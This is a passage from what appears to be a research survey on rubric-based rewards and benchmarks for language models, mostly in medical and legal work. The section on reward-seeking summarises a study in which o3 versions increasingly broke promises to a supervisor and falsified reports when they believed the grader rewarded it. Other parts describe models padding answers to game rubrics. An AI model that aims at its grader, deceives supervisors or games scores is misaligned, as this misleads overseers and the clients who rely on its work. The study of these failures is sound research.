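| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Shortening answers by 42% recovered about one point of appropriateness. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing credit for formatting and duplicates recovered none. This is a little surprising, because giving the conclusion more weight is the obvious way to fix the merger rubric. But only 13.5% of the criteria were critical. If the weights started out roughly equal, the critical criteria would have carried about 32% of the points even after tripling, so an answer could still earn most of the points from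 the other criteria.

A KL penalty penalizes the model for moving away from its behavior before training. A strong penalty kept appropriateness near its starting level, but coverage rose by less than two points, so the model had mostly stopped learning. A moderate penalty prevented most of the gain in coverage, yet appropriateness still fell almost as much as it did without a penalty.

The training data do not seem to be the cause either. When the researchers trained the model to imitate RubricHub's sample answers, appropriateness rose to 66.3. Each sample had the highest rubric score of six candidates, so mild selection on a rubric did no visible harm. The comparison is loose, because the samples may have been better than anything a 4B model writes on its own.

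Every reward that did not score criteria separately and add up the points did better, and most of them did about equally well. Having the grader read the original checklist and give one overall score from 1 to 10 matched ProRubric. So did a version that gave partial credit within groups, which scored 36.3. The researchers therefore do not claim that all-or-nothing groups are best. The failure clauses may have contributed 2.3 points, but ProRubric's three runs ranged from 34.5 to 39.8, so that difference could be chance.

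ProRubric still finished 17 points below the untrained model. A larger, 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, scoring 62.5 before training, 29.5 under the additive reward and 45.8 under ProRubric. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, because the untrained model's cautious answers left out much of what the rubrics required. Adding material across groups still raised the score, which helps explain why ProRubric's answers grew to more than three times the original length.

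Missing criteria and additive scoring both seem to cause problems. In another experiment, the researchers added a single criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Under ordinary additive scoring, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as grouping all the other criteria did. Combined with ProRubric, it raised appropriateness to 43.1. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new criterion is close to what the held-out physician criteria check, but the result still supports Mahmoud and colleagues' view that rubrics leave important failures unspecified.

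### Where answers did not collapse

To compare four domains, the researchers scored 200 answers in each on the same four general criteria, such as whether the answer dealt with the main request first and avoided unnecessary material. Additive training lowered the score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing.

Two graders that saw no rubric gave similar results at the extremes. Both preferred the untrained model in medicine, as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel had, and almost always preferred the trained model in writing. They also leaned towards the trained model in dialogue. They disagreed in science, where one preferred the untrained model 90% of the time and the other 1%, leaving out ties, apparently because they valued completeness and focus differently.

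Part of the explanation is how easily a model can meet the criteria. In medicine, naming an item earned about a third as much as adding a substantial passage. In science, naming an item earned no detectable reward, because a typical criterion requires a derivation. A science model could still raise its reward by adding correct but unrequested material, and its answers lost focus. Grouping the original science criteria recovered little, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5 of the 11.2 points. The wording of the criteria mattered more in science than in medicine.

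The researchers do not know why writing improved. They also cannot separate the effect of the domain from the effect of rubric structure, because the science rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria and the others about 30. Grouping also does worse where breadth is the goal. On a test of literature reviews, ProRubric scored 61.1 and the additive reward 62.9.

Nobody has run this comparison on legal work. Like medical rubrics, legal rubrics are long, but many of their criteria require specific findings that a model cannot produce by naming a topic. A contract review aims to find every clause of a certain kind, so it may also be more like a literature review than like a reply to a worried parent.

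### All-pass grading in Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

*All-pass grading* puts every criterion into a single group and counts a task as done only if the answer meets them all. Harvey made this the main score for its Legal Agent Benchmark. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) argue in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* that a deal report identifying eight of ten risks is "materially incomplete", not 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the price or surface after closing.

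An additive score would hide a missed issue in the change-of-control memo for the fictional $458 million acquisition. The memo's 57 criteria cover nine legal issues, with four to nine criteria for each. They check the underlying facts, how serious the problem is, how much money is at stake and what the client should do. If all 57 counted equally, a memo that missed one issue entirely but met every other criterion would still score between 84% and 93%.

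But some of the criteria concern formatting, and all-pass grading fails an answer for a formatting fault just as it does for a missed contract. German examiners reserve automatic failure for cardinal errors. A supervising partner would also distinguish a memo that needs one more date from one that needs rewriting.

The choice of criteria therefore matters a great deal, and Harvey, the company that chose them, sells legal AI. Bob Ambrogi, a lawyer and journalist, notes on LawSites that Harvey's team decided, in consultation with its research partners, what good legal work looks like. He does not think this makes the benchmark unreliable, but he wants lawyers to keep it in mind.

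*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported in May 2026 that the leading model, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 7.1% of tasks. By 19 November, Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), an independent run on 120 private tasks. It met 96.3% of the criteria but completed 27.1% of the tasks.

### How to read 96% and 27%

It is tempting to conclude that the model does almost everything well and then leaves out something vital. Arithmetic alone would produce a gap like this, however. Harvey's public set has about 75,000 criteria for 1,250 tasks, or 60 per task. If a model met each criterion with a probability of 96.3%, independently of the rest, it would complete a 60-criterion task with probability

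$$0.963^{60} \approx 0.10$$

So independent errors would give a completion rate of roughly 10%, but the real rate is more than twice that. Part of the difference arises because rubrics vary in length, and short ones are much easier to complete. *RRSI* (2026), a paper on automatically improving the software that runs an agent, used 160 of Harvey's tasks and gives a range of 20 to 100 criteria per task. If the private tasks were spread evenly over that range, independent errors would give a rate of about 15%.

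Errors appear to cluster, because a model that overlooks a clause will probably also fail the criteria on its severity, cost and remedy, and because some tasks are harder than others. With 60 criteria per task, a 96.3% success rate leaves 2.2 unmet on average. If 27% of the memos meet every criterion, the others miss about three each on average. Those three failures could all come from one missed legal issue, or they could be three misplaced headings, and the all-pass score does not show which.

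### One bad criterion can sink a task

Before the November results, Harvey found 17 criteria in the private set that no answer could meet, and removed them. If each belonged to a different task, 17 of the 120 tasks, or 14%, were impossible to complete. With about 60 criteria per task, they would have lowered an additive score by only about 0.2 percentage points. A criterion that takes one side of an unsettled legal question has a similar effect.

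Faulty grading does the same. Vals AI found that graders needed to see the tracked changes in Word files to assess edited contracts, and had to fix the software that read the files. Small random errors also accumulate. If a grader had an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each met criterion, a flawless memo graded on 60 criteria would pass only 55% of the time.

Small leads on such a benchmark mean little. Two graders each decide whether a model has completed each of the 120 tasks, and Vals AI averages their pass rates. Gemini 4 Argon's 27.1% is 65 passes out of 240 verdicts, and the runner-up, Muse Ember, had 60. With 120 tasks, the standard error on such a score is about four percentage points, which is at least as large as the gap between first place and fifth.

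Versions of the benchmark also differ in their software, instructions and graders. In July, Artificial Analysis required exact file names, used a single grader and supplied its own prompts. It found that Claude Sonnet 5 completed 5.0% of tasks. On another version, Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, the same model scored 8.6%. Mercor says its scores show how often an agent gets everything right, not how close it comes.

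### Faults that no criterion lists

All-pass grading doesn't catch faults outside the rubric. A memo could meet all 57 criteria, invent a term in one of the contracts and still pass. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* now checks each piece of work against the documents supplied with the task. A material hallucination, an invented claim that would mislead the reader on a point of substance, reduces the score for that task to zero. Harvey had found in studies that hallucinations strongly affected which work legal professionals preferred.

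The check makes a large difference to scores. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of criteria but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task, and scored 8.9%. Astra for Law 6.2 met 94.4% of criteria but averaged only 0.03 material hallucinations per task, and had the highest score, 20.8%.

It probably also explains much of the disagreement with Vals AI, which does not penalize unlisted hallucinations. The table shows six models in both sets of results, each at the highest-effort setting that Artificial Analysis lists.

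| Model | Tasks completed, Vals AI | Score, Artificial Analysis | Material hallucinations per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.1% | 11.1% | 0.05 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

GPT-6.2 Astra rises from fourth of these six to first. The two models that rarely invent anything score about the same in both versions, while three of the other four lose about half their score. Claude Fable 5.2 is an exception, so the graders and software must matter too. The check also covers only one kind of unlisted fault, so a memo that reports every document accurately but gives bad advice on an issue outside the rubric would still pass.

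### Making only some criteria mandatory

A rubric can make the decisive points mandatory and add up the rest. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) does this for 223 professional tasks in which the obvious approach is wrong. One task is to write a performance plan for an employee whose file shows that they are a protected whistleblower. An answer that misses any mandatory criterion scores zero, and these criteria target the mistakes that practitioners expected.

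Claude Opus 4.6, the best of 16 models in that April test, met the mandatory criteria on 27.9% of tasks. Answers that failed the mandatory criteria still met about half of the others. Under an additive score, a well-organized performance plan that exposed the employer to a lawsuit would have earned points for meeting those other criteria.

Software benchmarks use similar designs. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), task authors mark some criteria as *blockers*. An agent that fails a blocker cannot get full credit. Other requirements are preconditions that carry no points. Partial credit is still useful there because four of the models earned full marks on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, so a pass/fail score would barely have separated them.

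Strict grading can also leave a training algorithm with nothing to learn from, because if all of a model's answers to a question fail, their scores don't differ. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* put all the medical criteria into one group, in about two thirds of the sets of eight answers, all eight received the same reward. A model that completed a legal task one time in ten would fail all eight attempts 43% of the time.

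Harvey trained its own legal model, Tenet, with a reward that included the share of criteria met, the number of legal issues solved, and a bonus for meeting every criterion. Tenet completed almost twice as many held-out benchmark tasks as the model it started from, a gain of nine percentage points. Harvey published no comparison with a purely additive reward, so it is unclear how much the combined reward helped.

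A high pass mark is simpler than any of these designs, but the choice of mark matters. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, 53.9% of runs reached 75% of the points, 31.7% passed at 85% and 7.4% at 95%. The benchmark uses 85% and also fails any run with a very low score on one component of its rubric. Dropping that second condition would have let only five more runs pass, so a good total rarely hid a very bad component there. On Harvey's deal memo, with its criteria weighted equally, an 85% mark would pass a memo that missed an entire legal issue with eight or fewer criteria.

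## How training and search push agents towards the criteria

Rare grading errors can matter much more when a developer uses the scores to choose among many answers. Suppose one in a hundred of a model's merger memos gets full marks it does not deserve, and no sound memo gets full marks. A firm that has the model write one memo gets one of these flawed memos 1% of the time. That rises to about 10% if the firm keeps the highest-scoring of ten memos, and to 63% if it keeps the highest-scoring of a hundred, although the grader is no less accurate.

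Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, so a trick that first appears in one answer in a hundred may later appear in most. Some developers also let software rewrite an agent's prompts and tools, and keep the edits that raise its score. This leaves the model unchanged but still moves the agent towards whatever the grader rewards. Researchers call this push towards higher scores optimization pressure.

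*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured its effect in 2022 on learned reward models, which predict how much people would like an answer. One model stood in for people's true preferences, and a second was trained to imitate it. As optimization against the second model increased, the first model's scores rose, peaked and then fell. Scores followed the same pattern in Mahmoud and colleagues' later weak-grader run in medicine.

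### Why errors among the best answers do the most damage

A rubric can separate good answers from bad ones and still fail to separate excellent answers from good ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the best answers do most of the damage in training. Their argument starts from training with a KL penalty on changes from the model's original behavior. In theory, the best outcome of such training is

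$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$ before training, $\pi_r$ is the same probability after training, and $r$ is the score. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty and so increases the optimization pressure. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one answer scores 0.5 higher than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other's by about 148.

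Zhang and colleagues measure true quality by rank, so an answer of quality 0.9 is better than 90% of the untrained model's answers. They assume that a faulty reward puts answers in the wrong order but spreads the scores out in the same way. The average quality after training is then

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\, e^{u/\beta}\, du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du}$$

where $q(u)$ is the true quality of answers that score $u$. The exponential gives high scores nearly all the weight. With $\beta = 0.1$, the top fifth of scores carries 86% of it and the bottom half less than 1%.

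If a rubric ranks the worse half of answers correctly but the better half backwards, an average answer gets the top score. With such a rubric, average quality rises from 0.50 to about 0.63 as the penalty weakens, then falls back towards 0.50. If the rubric instead ranks the worse half backwards and the better half correctly, average quality keeps rising towards 1. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reward which ranks only the top 10% correctly can perform almost as well as a perfect one under moderate pressure.

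The theory assumes that equally good answers always get equal scores, which is not true of real rubrics. Padding can raise a memo's score without changing the quality of its advice. So the theory shows where errors matter most, but not which errors a rubric will contain.

#### Refining a rubric on strong answers

A weak model seldom writes excellent answers, so Zhang and colleagues took examples from stronger models. GPT-4.1 wrote an initial rubric for each question, then compared two strong answers and added or revised criteria to separate them. The longer version of the method used the current rubric to score a pool of answers, had GPT-4.1 compare the top two, and repeated the process. In one medical case, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them met.

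The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, with each set of rubrics. The win rates below are against a stronger version of the same model. The other columns give scores out of 100 on HealthBench and on the finance questions of *PRBench*, which have expert-written rubrics.

| Rubrics used in training | Health win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | PRBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
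| Initial | 21.7% | 30.0 | 37.2% | 26.9 |
| Refined on one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 29.1 | 39.1% | 26.9 |
| Refined on one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 31.6 | 42.2% | 28.4 |
| Refined on four excellent pairs | 31.4% | 33.5 | 48.9% | 29.6 |
| Refined on four excellent pairs from varied models | 34.4% | 35.1 | 49.6% | 30.2 |

Better examples produced better rubrics, and the finance results are rare evidence on training from outside medicine and science. But GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. Zhang and colleagues used the same model for both so that differences in preference between writer and judge would not affect the comparison. The win rates therefore show how closely the trained models' answers matched GPT-4.1's preferences. The two benchmarks are more independent, though both add up points and the HealthBench score used here does not account for length.

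Even the refined rubrics were poor at ranking strong answers. The initial rubrics gave the higher score to the answer GPT-4.1 preferred in 40.3% of pairs of strong answers, and the last set in the table did so in 47.9%, with ties counted as wrong. In longer training runs, quality peaked early and then fell under the initial rubrics, and it fell later under the refined ones. The method also finds only differences between answers, so if two excellent memos overlook the same tax problem, comparing them will not produce a criterion about it.

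### Tuning an agent's software on Harvey's tasks

An agent's prompts, tools and control software can also adapt to a rubric. *RRSI* compares several methods in which a language model proposes edits to this software and keeps those that score well. The underlying model was Claude Opus 4.8 throughout. The researchers tuned the software on 120 tasks from Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark and held out another 40. They also tested the tuned software, without further changes, on three other benchmarks of professional work. The Harvey scores are the percentage of criteria met.

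| Software | Harvey, tuning tasks | Harvey, held-out tasks | Other benchmarks, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Tuned with Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| Tuned with TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| Tuned with RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

Two earlier methods, Meta-Harness and TTHE, also added to the agent's instructions. Meta-Harness added a compulsory 730-word procedure. It opened with a statement that a strict rubric would decide the agent's score and that the grader would read only the finished file. It then required the agent to cover each item's citation, controlling rule, severity, consequence and recommended fix. TTHE added about 8,500 words, of which about 1,000 applied only to marked-up documents.

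Neither method had copied in task names or answers. Meta-Harness had learned what Harvey's rubrics generally reward, which helps on any Harvey task. That is probably why it did as well as RRSI on the held-out tasks. Testing on held-out tasks shows whether an agent has memorized the tuning tasks, but not whether it has learned the rubric style that both sets of tasks share.

The Meta-Harness instructions may also have improved the legal work. A good risk memo should explain how serious each risk is and what to do about it, and there is little reason why telling an agent to do this would help with other kinds of professional work. The Harvey scores come from a model grader, so they don't show whether a lawyer would prefer the new memos.

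RRSI tries to prevent overfitting by restricting the edits. Each proposal may combine up to three edits at first and only one by the end. Before a proposal is tested, a language model reads the new code and rejects anything specific to the benchmark. A change that needs much more computation is accepted only if the improvement is larger than the variation between repeated runs. Over 20 rounds, RRSI accepted four edits. They made the agent check its coverage before finishing and reread its own files for problems, such as a missing figure from the source documents.

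These checks also helped on a different benchmark, GDPval, where three models compare the agent's work with a human expert's. The agent's win rate rose from 48.8% to 52.3%, and a second, independent tuning run reached 51.7%. The comparison used no task rubric, so the gain is better evidence of improvement than another rubric score would be, though model judges can be biased towards the same presentation.

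#### Learning from a fictional law firm's files

In *Recursa*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) let an agent write its own instructions and notes. They used Firm Knowledge, a part of Harvey's benchmark with 9,288 files from a fictional law firm and 250 questions about them. The agent first explored the files and practised on questions it had made up. It then attempted 150 training questions, studied the feedback and revised its notes. The researchers kept the other 100 questions for testing and chose the split so that both sets were about equally hard.

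With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the share of test questions on which the answer met every criterion rose from 30% to 55%, but the average share of criteria met rose only from 80.0% to 84.1%. With Qwen3.8-Flash, the first measure rose from 35% to 46% and the second from 83.2% to 84.4%. The agent had mostly learned to finish answers that were already nearly complete.

The 55% figure probably overstates the gain, because it comes from the best of five rounds on the test questions. The other rounds scored between 43% and 52%, and the round with the best training score reached 48%. With 100 questions, the standard error is about five points, so much of the variation between rounds could be chance. An improvement from 30% to 48% would still be substantial. But the test questions concern the same firm and files, so the results do not show how well the notes would work at another firm.

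Some of what the agent learned is ordinary legal skill. In one task, it had to find the most recently signed deal with a no-shop covenant, which stops a seller from seeking other buyers. The untrained agent counted only clauses headed "No-Shop". After learning, it also searched for "Exclusivity" and "No Solicitation", read what the clauses actually restricted, and found a later deal.

Another lesson came from a task about which of the firm's intellectual property matters had settled. The agent learned to identify these matters by the practice group named in the firm's records, so it left out an employment dispute that included a trade-secret claim. Leaving it out fits the benchmark's definition, but a partner looking for trade-secret experience might have wanted the case, so this lesson is harder to classify.

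The agent could also have learned from bad criteria. Zhu and colleagues found 46 criteria, spread over 30 questions, that conflicted with the question or the source documents. Under one, an internal memo counted as proof of a loan's terms, but the signed credit agreement that listed the same terms did not. An agent tuned on that criterion would learn to cite the weaker document. The researchers corrected these criteria after checking the disputed ones against the files.

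An agent can also fit its output to one grader's preferences. Nagl warns that model graders reward output that exploits what an optimizer has learned about their disposition. On Swiss law exams, prompts tuned with a strict grader overfitted to it. A firm that tunes its prompts this way should check the results with a grader it didn't use for tuning.

### Do models come to aim at the grader?

In ordinary rubric training, the model never sees the rubric, and it can learn to add disclaimers even if nothing tells it that a grader exists. By contrast, Meta-Harness told its agent about the grading scheme, and coding agents sometimes find the grading program in their workspace. An agent that can read the criteria can follow them directly instead of having to guess what a grader would want.

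*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models make such guesses and act on them, which the researchers call *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a model that serves the grader acts like one that serves its developer whenever the same behaviour satisfies both. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the developer and about the grader.

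They took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities training run with no safety training. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company style guides, which described graders as wanting one thing and OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only what graders and leaders wanted, so the model had no example of an AI's behavior to imitate. They used documents rather than the simpler method of stating the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might have recognized the test and adjusted its behavior.

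Most of the experiments used choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the documents described the grader as in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or fictional EU regulations. When the conflict was between two of those three instead, the model's choices changed much less over training.

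Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
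| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. By late in training, whether the model kept its word depended largely on what it believed about its grader.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most cases. It was less reliable for the version trained to please users, which appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that version.

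The findings apply to coding tasks and to unreleased versions of one model. The increase was uncertain on some of the tests, possibly because the model did not always recall the documents. The method cannot distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pursues it for some other purpose. Nobody has run this test on a model trained with legal or medical rubrics.

The distinction would matter to a law firm. A model that adds disclaimers out of habit does so for every reader, but a model that aims at the grader might write carefully when it expects a grader to check its work and carelessly when it expects only a client to read it. Its good test scores would then be weaker evidence of how it behaves in practice.

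More varied training might make this worse. *Physics of RL* argues from a simple mathematical model that diverse training favors reward-seeking over habits that happen to score well. Working out what the grader rewards can help on any rubric, while a trick that works on one may fail on the next. This prediction is theoretical, and instance-specific rubrics would be a good way to test it.

### Rubric Dropout

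Some remedies change the reward during training, such as grouping criteria that must hold together. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead randomly leaves part of the rubric out of the reward. If a tidy bulleted summary earns a point on every question at every step, the model will soon produce one every time. With dropout, the summary earns that point only some of the time.

At each training step, the algorithm picks a random share of a question's criteria to ignore, always keeping at least three, and scores the answers on the rest:

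$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, w_k\, s_k}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it, and $m_k$ is 1 if the algorithm has kept it. The model writes 16 answers to each question. Training compares these answers with one another, so the algorithm scores all 16 on the same selection of criteria, then uses a new selection at the next step. The method needs no extra calls to the grader.

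Dropout may work because it makes narrow advantages noisy. Suppose one answer leads by four points on a single criterion, while another leads by one point on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being kept, both answers lead by two points on average. But the first lead is either four points or zero, while the second is between one and three points 88% of the time. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from answers that are better in several ways. Yang and colleagues present this as intuition, not as an established explanation.

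They trained small models on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 training steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the models' answers to separate test questions. The table shows Sonnet's scores for the largest model they trained, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
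| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. It barely changed the peak itself in medicine and raised it a little in science. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a better result than continuing to the end with dropout, but a developer would need some signal that quality had peaked, which the training score doesn't provide.

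The medical gain is also fragile. Most settings had only one run, but the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model twice on medicine with half the criteria dropped. The first run averaged 26.2 over steps 400 to 600, three points above ordinary training, but the second averaged 23.1, which was no better. The seven-point gain in science looks more solid, but it comes from a single run at each setting.

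#### Near-duplicate criteria

Random dropout works less well when several criteria reward the same content. One medical rubric, about the age at which children get a common elbow injury, had separate criteria for linking the risk to loose ligaments, explaining how ligaments strengthen with age, giving a numbered list of anatomical factors and using the exact phrase "ligament laxity". If three criteria reward the same content and each independently has an even chance of dropping out, all three drop out only one time in eight, and the content is still rewarded the rest of the time.

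*Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. This method scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six of the paper's comparisons. The largest gain comes from the medical setting that had two runs of each method, and it compares only the later runs. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

Yang and colleagues also gave more weight to criteria that some answers met and others missed, since these carry the most information. This did worse than using the unchanged rubric, scoring 27.0 in medicine against 28.2. They suggest that the reweighting puts more pressure on the criteria the model is already learning to exploit.

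#### What dropout leaves unsolved

At step 600, the training grader still passed 87.1% of medical criteria under 50% dropout, while the stronger grader passed 52.3%. So the training grader was still giving a lot of undeserved credit. The stronger grader also marked against a rubric, so the experiment provides little evidence about faults that no criterion covers.

Dropout also treats shortcuts and decisive criteria alike. In the merger example, the conclusion is one criterion worth three points. When dropout removes only that criterion, Memo A scores seven out of seven despite giving the wrong advice, and Memo B scores three. A developer could exempt decisive criteria from dropout, which Yang and colleagues mention as an untested extension, but someone would have to decide which criteria are decisive.

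### Adding criteria as the model changes

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei et al., 2025) adds new criteria during training, whereas dropout works with those already in the rubric. A language model compares answers from the model in training with answers from a reference model and turns the differences into criteria. The reward can then respond to faults that appear only during training, which a rubric refined beforehand might miss. The method improved results by up to 8% over training with fixed rubrics.

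If merger memos started to discuss every clause in the contract, for example, comparing them with shorter memos might produce a criterion against discussing irrelevant clauses. But this depends on whether the model comparing the memos identifies the extra discussion as a fault. If the model tends to score longer memos higher, it may write criteria that reward the extra length. It will probably miss an error that appears in both memos, such as reliance on the same overruled case. A changing rubric also makes training scores hard to compare over time, because 80% under today's criteria may represent better or worse work than 80% under last week's. The developer still needs a fixed set of held-out criteria to see whether the answers are improving.

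*AdvancedIF* (He and colleagues, 2025), a paper on instruction-following, targets tricks that developers already know about. According to Yang and colleagues, its method adds a fixed set of criteria that penalize known failures. A legal version might deduct points when an agent assures the reader that its memo addresses every issue, or when it recommends "further review" of every contract. Such criteria take little effort to apply, but someone has to write them, and the grader has to recognize each trick when it appears in a new form.

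General prohibitions avoid the need to list every trick. Ryu and colleagues added two to their medical rubrics, one against unnecessary content and one against incorrect claims, but they barely helped. Specific prohibitions are easier to grade but also easier to get around. If the rubric penalizes "further review recommended", a model may, with enough training, learn to write "counsel should consider this provision carefully", which tells the client just as little.

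## Rubric scores compared with experts' own judgement

Most evidence that answers can get worse while their rubric scores rise comes from model graders, and professionals might judge the same answers differently. Several studies in law have compared rubric scores with lawyers' own judgement, and the results at first seem to conflict. In one, attorneys using rubrics could barely tell better work from worse. In others, giving a model a rubric brought its grades close to those of law professors.

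### JudgmentBench

*JudgmentBench*, by Yang and colleagues, is the most direct test of whether rubrics rank legal work correctly. Such a test needs a way to tell which work is better without relying on rubrics or preferences. Court results are unsuitable because a good brief can lose on bad facts, so the researchers tried to produce better and worse work on purpose.

The study used 30 tasks from Harvey's BigLaw Bench, 16 on transactions and 14 on litigation. Claude Opus 4.6 was told to do each task at an excellent, good or intermediate level on six qualities, such as depth of analysis, completeness and willingness to take a position. It wrote 50 versions at each level. An attorney with over 30 years of experience had reviewed several ways of varying the quality and found this one realistic.

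The graders were 51 attorneys with a median of ten years' experience. For each task, an attorney saw one version from each of the three levels. The attorney either scored all three versions with the task's expert-written rubric or chose the better version in each possible pair, with no ties allowed. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

| Measure | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
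| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Tasks where "excellent" came out above "intermediate" | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Single comparisons that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the work was ranked in the intended order, and 0 means the ranking was unrelated to that order. By chance, the "excellent" work would rank above the "intermediate" work on about 15 of the 30 tasks.

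The rank correlations overstate the difference between pairwise choices and rubric scores for any one attorney, because they come from pooled results, with about 17 choices for each pair of levels on each task. If 17 attorneys choose independently and each is correct 67% of the time, their majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling rubric scores also removes individual noise, but it doesn't correct the order if the rubric ranks the levels wrongly. For a single comparison, the advantage of pairwise choices was 12.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 18.6).

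The rubrics did badly mainly because most criteria did not separate the levels. When the researchers compared versions from different levels on the same criterion, the two earned equal points about three quarters of the time. "Excellent" work earned more points than "intermediate" work in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. One would expect this from presence criteria, since two memos that both mention a clause earn the same point even if only one analyzes it. Some rubrics were also very short. The task closest to the merger example, finding the provisions in a services agreement that a change of control would trigger, had three criteria.

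#### Model graders

The researchers also had eight models grade the work by both methods. All eight matched the intended order more often with pairwise choices. The table shows how often five of the models matched that order in individual comparisons.

| Grader | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attorneys | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
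| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

A Claude model wrote all the versions, and the instructions may have caused differences in style or length that another model picks up easily and a lawyer ignores. The results therefore do not show that Claude Opus 4.8 is a better judge of legal work than the attorneys.

With the rubric, GPT-5.4 did worse than chance, and penalties were the reason. From "intermediate" to "excellent", the points it awarded rose from 9.4 to 10.3 on average, but the points it deducted rose from 1.9 to 3.0. Without the deductions, its scores put "excellent" above "intermediate" on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. GPT-5.4 may simply have been too quick to find faults in longer documents. But perhaps the longer documents really did contain more faults. In that case the rubric noticed something true, and the "excellent"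 work was not as excellent as the instructions intended. (For the attorneys, removing the deductions made little difference.)

### How much of the preference was for length

In 99.3% of the attorneys' pairwise comparisons, the higher-level version was also the longer one, so an attorney who always picked the longer document would have had a nearly perfect score. "Excellent" work was typically about twice as long as "intermediate" work.

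To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the attorneys to rejudge a total of 300 pairs. The "excellent" version stayed the same, but the model rewrote the other version to be longer than it by the same amount it had been shorter. For example, if the "excellent" version had 2,000 words and the other had 1,000, the rewrite would have about 3,000. The attorneys now preferred the "excellent" version 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

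The researchers estimated the role of length with a simple model:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

$L$ is the advantage associated with being longer, and $Q$ is the remaining advantage. Solving gives $L$ = 13.3 percentage points and $Q$ = 7.0, so about two thirds of the original preference was associated with length. Under this model, attorneys would choose the "excellent" document 57.0% of the time if both documents were the same length. That is not much better than the 54.2% from rubric scores, although the two figures cover different comparisons and length may have helped the rubric scores too.

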